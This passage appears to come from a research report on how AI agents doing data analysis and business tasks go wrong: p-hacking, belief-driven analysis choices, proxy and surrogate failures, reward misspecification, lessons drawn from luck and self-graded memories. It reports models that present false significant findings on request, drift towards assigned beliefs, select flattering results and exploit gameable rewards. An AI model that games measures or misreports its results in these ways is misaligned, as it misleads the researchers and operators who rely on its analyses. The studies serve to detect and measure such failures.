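The agent's selection has to depend on the results in about the same way in a small subsample as in the full dataset. This can fail if some other effect is large enough to influence the agent's choice among 2,000 people but can't be distinguished from noise among 200. More reruns can't fix that mismatch. The agent also has to repeat its analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely with a prompt as open as "find me something interesting".

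The agent has to describe its analysis truthfully, and its code has to do what the description says. Otherwise the copies can't tell whether their analyses match. For the restaurant study, the researchers had a stronger model check Luna's judgements.

The test also has to be one that would be valid without the selection. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 identified outliers in cancer data but still used a linear regression, and the outliers produced a false finding. Rerunning the agent wouldn't correct this mistake. It also can't reproduce the choices of a person who reads the first answer and rewrites the prompt.

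Finally, the data must be made up of independent sampling units, such as people or restaurants. This excludes time series, so the method doesn't yet cover backtests. Selecting days at random would scramble the price history that a trading rule needs. Gunsilius and colleagues mention drawing blocks of consecutive observations instead, but say this would need further assumptions and a separate proof. Drawing companies rather than days would keep each price history whole, but the companies wouldn't be independent because share prices tend to rise and fall together.

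The immigration study also fits the theory's assumptions poorly. The theory relies on subsamples that are a small fraction of the data, but the study sampled by country, and each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries.

### Agents with assigned beliefs

A belief about what the data should show puts pressure on an agent, as does a request for a compelling finding. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether coffee is good for health and whether immigration reduces support for welfare. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

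On all four questions, the agents' reports differed on average in the direction of their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that analysed the same survey. Shuffling the immigration figures between countries and years left a smaller gap, so the remaining gap didn't depend on any real pattern in the data.

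Pro- and anti-immigration agents obtained nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine. When the first models showed a negative effect, one anti-immigration agent took it as evidence. A pro-immigration agent with a similar estimate attributed it to differences between countries and planned to control for them. The gap widened further when the agents chose which models to report, because they tended to pick ones that suited their beliefs.

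An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. These figures are rough, since the human experts often disagreed with one another. Even a perfect reviewer would have had trouble detecting the selection, because each reviewer saw a summary of one analysis and not the 99 that the agent had left out. Thousands of analyses of the same data passed review, and 71% of their estimates were negative.

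Miao and colleagues use this collection of analyses to calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among acceptable analyses of the same data. To compute it, they take the share of analyses with a result at least as high and the share with one at least as low, then double the smaller. Of 897 results reported by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random.

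The m-value depends on which beliefs the researchers assign, since adding agents with more extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary. It also doesn't test whether a finding is true, because if a dataset is misleading by chance, most analyses of it may be misleading in the same way. Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the reruns showed that Luna had selected it partly for its p-value.

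### A study in which beliefs made little difference

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the same immigration question. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods but hardly moved their average estimates. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

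They then told the agents more directly to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The estimates again changed little. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex. But Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of its 20 runs, up from two, and Codex supported it in five, up from three.

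Claude Code's conclusions changed mainly because it stopped committing to a rule for reaching them. With the ordinary prompt, it quoted a rule from the plan in 10 of its 20 conclusions, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be significantly negative. It did so in only two with the new instruction. Comparing only the estimates would not have revealed this change, so a pre-registered plan needs to specify which results would count as support.

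### Why the studies disagree

| Request | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report one compelling finding from data with no effects (Gunsilius and colleagues) | GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 54% to 98% report a significant effect |
| Hold a belief, fit 100 models and choose one (Miao and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Estimates shift towards the belief |
| The same design, repeated (Gunsilius and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | No shift towards the belief |
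| Hold a belief and reach a verdict (Alizadeh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | No clear shift |
| Select results that match the hypothesis (Alizadeh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Support rises from 10% to 90% |
| Select results that match the hypothesis (Alizadeh and colleagues) | GPT 5.5 | Support rises from 15% to 25% |

The best evidence is about the choice of model. Gunsilius and colleagues fixed errors in the forking-paths study's data file and reran its immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its belief.

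The wording of the request also matters. Luna ignored its assigned beliefs, but when asked for something compelling, it reported false findings in 97 of 99 trials. An agent's response to one kind of pressure is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

Differences in how the researchers organised the search and measured its results may also have contributed. The agents in the forking-paths study had to fit 100 models over ten rounds, which gave their choices time to drift, and the main comparison used only the model each agent selected. Alizadeh's agents decided how many models to fit, on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex. The study averaged the results of all these models, so one flattering choice would barely change the average. No study has varied only the length of the search, so its effect is unknown.

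### Pre-registering for the next language model

Some studies use a language model to produce the data, for example by sorting thousands of texts into categories. A researcher can change the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. Ordinary pre-registration gives little protection, because the researcher could have tried many prompts before registering one.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing hypotheses with a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The first eligible model released afterwards produces the data for the test. Nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model, and a prompt that pushes one model towards a label often doesn't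 have the same effect on another.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The correct answer was always no, because public chatbots didn't exist yet. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

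Manipulation that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The researchers also pre-registered their own experiment in March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks because 53% is a low threshold. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Of all valid diary results, 24% reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those that followed a success on the previous model. Most of the successes were therefore probably luck, which any fresh test would have exposed. In the review task, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, so some combinations did tend to mislead successive models, and pre-registration can't remove an error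 that the next model shares.

The procedure seems to have little downside. When Thomas and colleagues created diary datasets with real differences, a test with the next model confirmed them about as often as a second test with the same model. The median wait for an eligible model was about ten days. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection, since at least one combination still worked on four of the six models released after the registration. A researcher could register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeded, so readers need a registry that shows all of them.

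The proposal suits tasks in which a model labels or generates the data, but the researchers have tested it only on questions with two possible answers. It doesn't help when an agent runs an ordinary regression on a fixed dataset, because the next model would calculate the same p-value. It doesn't create new market prices for a backtest either, and a later model may have read about more of the test period.

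## When can a short-term measure stand in for a long-term outcome?

Counting trials, rerunning an agent and waiting for new data help show whether a high score was luck. They don't help when the score is accurate but still favours the wrong option. Suppose an option's score is its quality plus its gaming, and its outcome is its quality minus half its gaming. Gaming here means anything that raises the score without doing the job.

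| Option | Quality | Gaming | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that picks the higher score chooses A and gets the worse outcome. Neither score contains any error, so more data would not change the ranking. Shrinkage, which corrects for scores that are high by chance, would pull both scores towards the mean by the same fraction, so A would still score higher.

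This is an example of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. But the law gives no way to tell which measures will fail. Medical researchers have worked on that question for decades, because a trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years.

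### What makes a proxy a surrogate

A proxy is a surrogate if there is evidence that changing it changes the outcome in the predicted way. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He required that once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The surrogate then captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome.

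The score in the table fails this test because the outcome depends on how an option got its score. An option with a quality of 4 and no gaming would also score 4, but its outcome would be 4 instead of −0.5.

The best-known real case of a short-term measure failing involves heart drugs. After a heart attack, people with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to keep taking it or to take a placebo.

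Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The trial randomised only patients whose heartbeats had responded to drug treatment, so a failure to improve the proxy is unlikely to explain the deaths.

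*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the risk:

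- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? The heart drugs presumably did.
- Could something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome? If a damaged heart produces both irregular beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place.
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters?

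The third problem can arise even when the proxy and the outcome never move in opposite directions for any individual. Suppose a change to a website adds two visits a week for half its users, who would keep subscribing anyway, and removes one visit a week for the other half, who tend to cancel when they visit less. Average visits rise by half a visit a week, but more people cancel.

A treatment's harm can also grow with its benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a cancer treatment whose risk of lethal toxicity rises in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate. Patients with better readings may live longer in general, yet improving the readings with this treatment may not extend anyone's life. A correlation between patients' readings and their survival is therefore not enough to show that a proxy is a good target, and researchers need to see what happened when treatments changed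 it.

### Predicting the outcome from several early measures

Few single measures capture everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs an experiment too recent to have long-term outcomes, and an older dataset that has the outcomes but needn't say who received the treatment:

1. In the older data, the researcher fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from early measures and from people's characteristics before treatment.
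2. The researcher collects the same measures in the new experiment.
3. The model predicts a long-term outcome for each participant. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. The average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group is the estimated long-term effect.

For example, a school district may want to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in older data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

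The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that treatment in the experiment was as good as random after allowing for people's earlier characteristics, which a randomised trial guarantees. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early measures. Smaller classes would violate it if they also improved children's social skills in ways that raised graduation rates but not test scores. The third, comparability, is that people with the same early measures and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets. It would fail if employers or colleges had changed their requirements between one dataset and the other.

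Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome, so the researcher can't use them to test surrogacy. Adding more early measures makes it less likely that part of the effect bypasses them all, but it doesn't remove confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that confounding can make the index overstate long-term effects and even predict a gain when the true effect is a loss. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method to address this problem.

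Confounding can bias the estimated long-term effect even when the experiment is randomised. People with a lot of free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. If a redesign raises everyone's use, a treated user probably has less free time than an untreated user with the same weekly use, because the redesign accounts for some of the treated user's activity. A model that predicts retention from weekly use, fitted to data without the redesign, predicts that both will stay equally long and so overestimates the redesign's effect.

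Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme that California had evaluated with randomised trials in four places. They built the index from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using the record of who had received training there. They then used it to estimate the programme's effect in Riverside without using Riverside's long-term results. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. A direct measurement would need about 2.4 times as many participants to be that precise. The index can be more precise than the outcome because it leaves out later ups and downs in people's working lives that are unrelated to the programme.

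This was a favourable test because all four places ran the same programme in the same state. Athey and colleagues also had to compare the index with the nine-year results to learn that six quarters were enough, and someone deciding after 18 months wouldn't have those results. They therefore suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

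The index has worked for choosing actions as well as estimating their effects. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers built rules for which customers a company should target. After the first month, an index-based estimate of the treatment's effect was indistinguishable from an estimate based on actual revenue over 18 months. Rules that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

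### How technology firms choose their proxies

Large online platforms each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, in which randomly chosen users see a change to the service. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the firms care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop on this problem, attended by experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

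A firm that has run some long experiments can use them to choose a proxy. Each experiment gives one data point, pairing a change's early effect on the proxy with its later effect on the outcome. If a line through these points shows that each 1% rise in weekly visits led to 0.4% more active users six months later, the firm can multiply a new experiment's effect on visits by 0.4 to estimate its later effect on active users. The experts preferred this to learning from ordinary user data, because randomisation deals with influences such as free time. In a 21-month experiment by the music service Pandora on how many ads to play, methods based on ordinary data often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. But using one data point per experiment requires many long experiments, which few platforms have.

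The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest choice, the early effect on the outcome measure itself. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports about the same rate of agreement for a surrogate index. But agreement is an easy standard, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right for about 79% of the two-month results. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% had a significantly positive result at two months. Those launches would have included 65% of all the changes with such a result.

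Most experts thought that effects rarely change direction, and that published examples exaggerate the danger because reversals make better stories. Sigerson and colleagues collected several:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Less time spent | More time spent than the control group after a year |
| Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar posts for some users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
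| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

In each case, the early measure counted activity, while the change affected how much people valued what they found. Product teams rarely propose making search results worse, but an agent rewarded for the number of searches would have an incentive to do so.

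### Actions that nobody has tried before

A line fitted to past experiments describes the kinds of changes that staff chose to test. Sigerson and colleagues point out that using it to predict the effect of a new change assumes the new change comes from the same pool. They advise adjusting the estimate when it is known how a change differs from earlier ones, and note that simple proxies can do badly for new products and radical changes.

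An agent that optimises the proxy changes the pool of options, and the worked case shows that this can reverse the relationship between score and outcome. Suppose quality and gaming are independent and normally distributed with means of zero, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between score and outcome is then the variance of quality minus half the variance of gaming. In past experiments, people rarely tried to game the score, so gaming had a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the covariance was 0.875. The agent looks for any way to raise the score and finds options in which gaming has a standard deviation of 2, so the covariance becomes −1.

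| | Past experiments | Agent's options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of gaming | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correlation between score and outcome | 0.76 | −0.32 |
| Expected outcome of the best score in 10 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Expected outcome of the best score in 100 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

A firm that checked the score against past experiments would find a correlation of 0.76 with the outcome and correctly conclude that the score had been a good guide. Among the agent's options, however, the same score is negatively correlated with the outcome, and searching longer makes the expected outcome worse. The formulas for score and outcome are the same in both cases, but the correlation turns negative once the variance of gaming is more than twice that of quality. The firm cannot use past data about honest options, however plentiful, to predict how much gaming an agent will find. The correlation was also negative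 in the misleading practice year on Everesteer's platform, but there the market had changed rather than the options.

Even experts write rewards that favor the wrong actions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write rewards for a simple game. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In this game, the program moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts had to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

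In a study by Booth and colleagues, one participant set the program's reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This ranking of the four states seems sensible, but the best strategy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. The program gets 0.3 on most steps there, while a trip to distant food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step. Of the experts, 53% submitted rewards that failed for at least some positions of the food and water, and 83% had judged each state in isolation. Booth and colleagues identify judging states in isolation as the main cause of the failures, because the program maximises its total reward over the whole game.

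### A simulated business with delayed consequences

In a business, a good step can lead to a bad total in many more ways. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built SMB Bench to study them in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. The agent buys fresh produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers.

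Each morning starts a new conversation, so the agent remembers only what it wrote in its notebook. It can query the sales records, compare suppliers' quotes and place orders. It can also switch on cover for a customer, so that if stock runs short, the business buys the missing goods at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price. The final score is the change in the value of the business after day 90.

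Many of the agent's choices have effects that appear late or not at all in its records. When a shelf is empty, the sales data don't show how many shoppers wanted the item. The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each with three versions whose records are identical on the first morning. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, they have cut their orders by two-thirds. In others, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

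Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each task and compared them with three programs that don't use a language model:

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program that follows expert wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
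| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-6 Luna) | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule estimates demand from the last 14 days and orders enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. Only three of the 16 models earned more than this rule, and their lead is small. On the 12 tasks with delayed damage, the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5.2's advantage includes zero, and GPT-6 Astra's barely excludes it.

The models often recorded a problem but didn't act on it. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in nine models' notebooks where a model had written down a demand forecast. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60% of the amount it had forecast. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

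In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in its notes that it should restock an item after a bad week, but raised its orders in only eight. The researchers used the replay feature to rerun those episodes with the orders that the notes called for, and the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it appeared with customer losses. In 323 runs where customers reacted to short deliveries, the model connected falling orders to its own shortfalls in 69. In only 12 of those did it extend cover to all six customers within three mornings of noting this. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on cover until day 71. Better proxies alone wouldn't fix such failures, since the models already had the information. But notes are an incomplete record of why a model acts. Bansal and colleagues also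 chose tasks in which delayed effects do noticeable damage, so an ordinary quarter might show a smaller gap.

### Better single decisions, worse quarters

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a model to do better. Their first attempt focused on one skill, reordering onions while accounting for demand that went unrecorded when shelves were empty. They scored each morning's onion order by comparing its expected profit margin with that of the order the fixed rule would have placed, rather than waiting for the end of the quarter. This gave the model a quick and relevant reward for every decision.

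Training raised the rewards reliably on the business used for training. Over the full 90 days, however, the value of the business fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other businesses. The researchers don't give the size of either change. Their audits traced the failure to three connections between decisions that the reward left out:

- **Shared trucks.** Suppliers charge a dispatch fee when an order is below a minimum weight, so the cost of an onion order depends on what else is on the truck.
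- **Ageing stock.** Produce bought today is still on the shelf tomorrow, when it may need a markdown and reduces how much the business should buy.
- **Shared cash.** Money spent on onions can't pay for other produce or for local purchases that protect a restaurant's delivery.

Suppose the model buys ten more cases of onions than the fixed rule would. The onions bring in an extra $60, so the reward for the decision is +$60. But they also fill the storeroom, and the business has to turn away a delivery of lettuce, which costs $45 in fees and lost sales. Leftover onions lose $15 to markdowns. The business is also too short of cash to complete a restaurant's order, and the restaurant later buys less, which costs another $25. The decision reduces the quarter's profit by $25, but because its reward was positive, training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

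The real rewards encouraged large orders of a single item in much the same way. In early versions of the training, the simulated warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter. The reward accurately measured the onion decision, but it failed Prentice's criterion because the order also affected the quarter's profit through trucks, storage and cash. More examples of onion decisions would have reinforced the same lesson. Ordinary overfitting may also help explain why the training didn't carry over to other businesses, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even a correct score omits these costs.

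Imitating successful buyers also went wrong. The researchers trained a smaller model to copy 65,235 actions from 44 of the most profitable runs. Its error in predicting new actions fell from 0.499 to 0.273, a success by the usual standard. But when the model ran the business from day 60, 17 of 24 attempts ended early because of mistakes such as malformed commands, and none beat the original run. This was probably because the public records contained the successful models' actions but not the reasoning that kept track of them.

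The next approach based the reward on final profit. The researchers restored a recorded run of the business to a morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model continue from there four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. Refused deliveries, spoilage and lost customers all reduce that profit, so the model couldn't gain by ignoring them.

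A reward based on the dollar amount worked less well than this yes-or-no reward. An attempt that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, and the training method compared each attempt with the average of its group. One crash in a group of four therefore made the other three attempts look excellent, including some that had finished more than $3,000 behind the recorded run. From the same starting points, the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell to 69%, compared with 94% under the yes-or-no reward. The two versions differed in other ways, so the form of the reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reward based on the right outcome can train a model badly if the method favors attempts merely for doing better than a very bad one.

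On a business that the researchers kept for one final test, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behaviour was clearer, as the trained model switched off customers' cover an average of once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It also lost more than $10,000 in only one of its 12 quarters, while the untrained model did so in three.

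More consistent cover didn't make the business profitable, because the model kept too little stock and relied on expensive local purchases. It spent $11,868 a quarter on them, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and most of that spending happened when a cheaper wholesale offer had been available. Protecting customers was a better target than the onion score, but it too was only one part of running the business well. The researchers could train on final profits only because the simulator reaches the end of a quarter almost immediately. A real wholesaler would wait up to a month for each reward.

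### Lessons written after bad luck

Agents can also learn without training, by writing lessons from past runs and reading them before the next one. Each run's result depends partly on luck, so an agent that draws a lesson from a single result may mistake bad luck for a bad decision. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 11 models on 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices.

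Each task had two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had used one tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing system for storing lessons. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the earlier run and one memory, and chose a tool for the next run.

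If the better tool had worked in 216 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, because it would lower the success rate only from 90.0% to 89.6%. After such a failure, the models chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant memory, but 11.6% of the time when given the lesson written from the failure, although the lesson contained no new evidence.

Lucky successes had no comparable effect. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.3% after reading an irrelevant memory. A lesson written from a failure also did little harm when the models read it after a success, so the harm came from the lesson and the reported failure together.

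Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. The other used the same instructions after both successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

| Model | Irrelevant memory | Lesson from the failure | Lesson with added note | Same instructions for both results |
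|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never made the mistake in the main comparison. In one lesson, Opus wrote that about one run in eight fails anyway and that the choice had been sound.

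Some of the 11.6% may not be mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson raised the share of wrong choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the rise was about 18 points. Without that statement, a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken, which would be a reason to switch. The experiment also covers only one lesson, read once. An agent that keeps hundreds of lessons might average out the luck, or it might avoid a good tool for so long that it never collects the evidence to correct itself.

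### Agents that grade their own memories

Nakayashiki's models had the result of the earlier run. When the outcome arrives late, an agent has to choose which past answers to reuse without that information. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

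Such errors can build up, because an agent that trusts a wrong memory is more likely to make another mistake and approve that too. Asadolahi and colleagues measured this with an agent that turned questions into database queries and stored each attempt with its own grade. It approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. They estimated that it would make errors on 32% of questions if all its trusted memories were correct. Without any feedback between memories and errors, the share of trusted memories that were wrong would be:

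0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 28%

But the error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of retrieved memories that were wrong. If p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, the error rate becomes 0.32 + 0.38p. Substituting this for 0.32 in the formula and solving for p gives 45%. The actual share was 42%.

Having a stronger model check the grades helped little. For Haiku's factual answers, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth rose only from 0.22 to 0.32 after GPT-5.4 regraded them, because GPT-5.4 tended to misjudge the same answers. Combining three models as judges was no better. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

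For the database agent, the outside evidence came from running the queries. The researchers lowered the grade of any stored query that crashed, returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. These checks don't require the correct answer, and about 90% of the queries they flagged were wrong. On 1,534 questions, the agent got 52.4% right with no memory, 54.0% with a memory that used its own grades, and 56.9% with one that used the corrected grades. These are averages over only two orderings of the questions, but the corrected grades did better in both. The agent did slightly better with a memory than without one even when two-fifths of the trusted examples were wrong.

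## What can be believed before all the outcomes are in?

Outcomes usually arrive a few at a time. A strategy that takes ten years to evaluate still produces a return in its first month, and if an agent makes hundreds of forecasts, some will come true or fail within weeks. An operator can learn from these early results but can easily read too much into them, especially if they overlap or the operator checks them often.

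### How long does proof take?

A t-statistic is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio (SR) times the square root of the number of years, so reaching the usual threshold of 2 takes about (2/SR)² years.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The times in the last column are longer because they allow for luck. After 16 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 still has an even chance of producing a t-statistic below 2. One strategy in Gencay's fund test bought assets whose prices had been rising, an approach with strong support in earlier research. It earned 55% over the nine holdout years, but its ratio of 0.49 gave a t-statistic of about 1.5.

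Making more bets a year shortens the wait for evidence if the bets are independent. Suppose each bet's expected profit is 0.05 times its standard deviation. The expected t-statistic after n bets is then 0.05√n, which reaches 2 after 1,600 bets. That takes 16 years at 100 bets a year, but one year at 1,600. Gencay points out that a firm making thousands of trades a day can collect enough evidence within months.

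Bets made at the same time are rarely independent. An agent that buys 100 different shares because it expects the market to rise has made something close to a single bet. If every pair of n bets has a correlation of ρ, the n bets provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent bets. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 bets provide as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and adding more bets can never raise that number above ten.

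Overlapping outcomes cause a similar problem. A year of daily predictions about the next 20 trading days covers fewer than 13 non-overlapping periods, so treating the 252 scores as independent inflates the t-statistic by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. An agent with no skill would then have a t-statistic above 2 about a third of the time, instead of about 2%. The operator can avoid this by scoring only every 20th prediction, or by using a standard error that allows for the overlap.

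### Why frequent checking inflates error

An ordinary significance test has a 5% error rate only if the operator decides in advance when to run it. If the operator instead checks after every batch of results and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, a lucky spell will lead them to accept a worthless strategy, while an unlucky spell only leads to another check.

| Number of equally spaced checks | Chance of accepting a worthless strategy |
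|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If the number of checks is unlimited, the chance that a worthless strategy will appear statistically significant at some point approaches 100%, because its t-statistic eventually crosses any fixed threshold. An operator who plans exactly ten checks can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value of about 0.01 at each one. But someone watching an agent's live results often doesn't know in advance how many times they will check.

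### Betting against the null hypothesis

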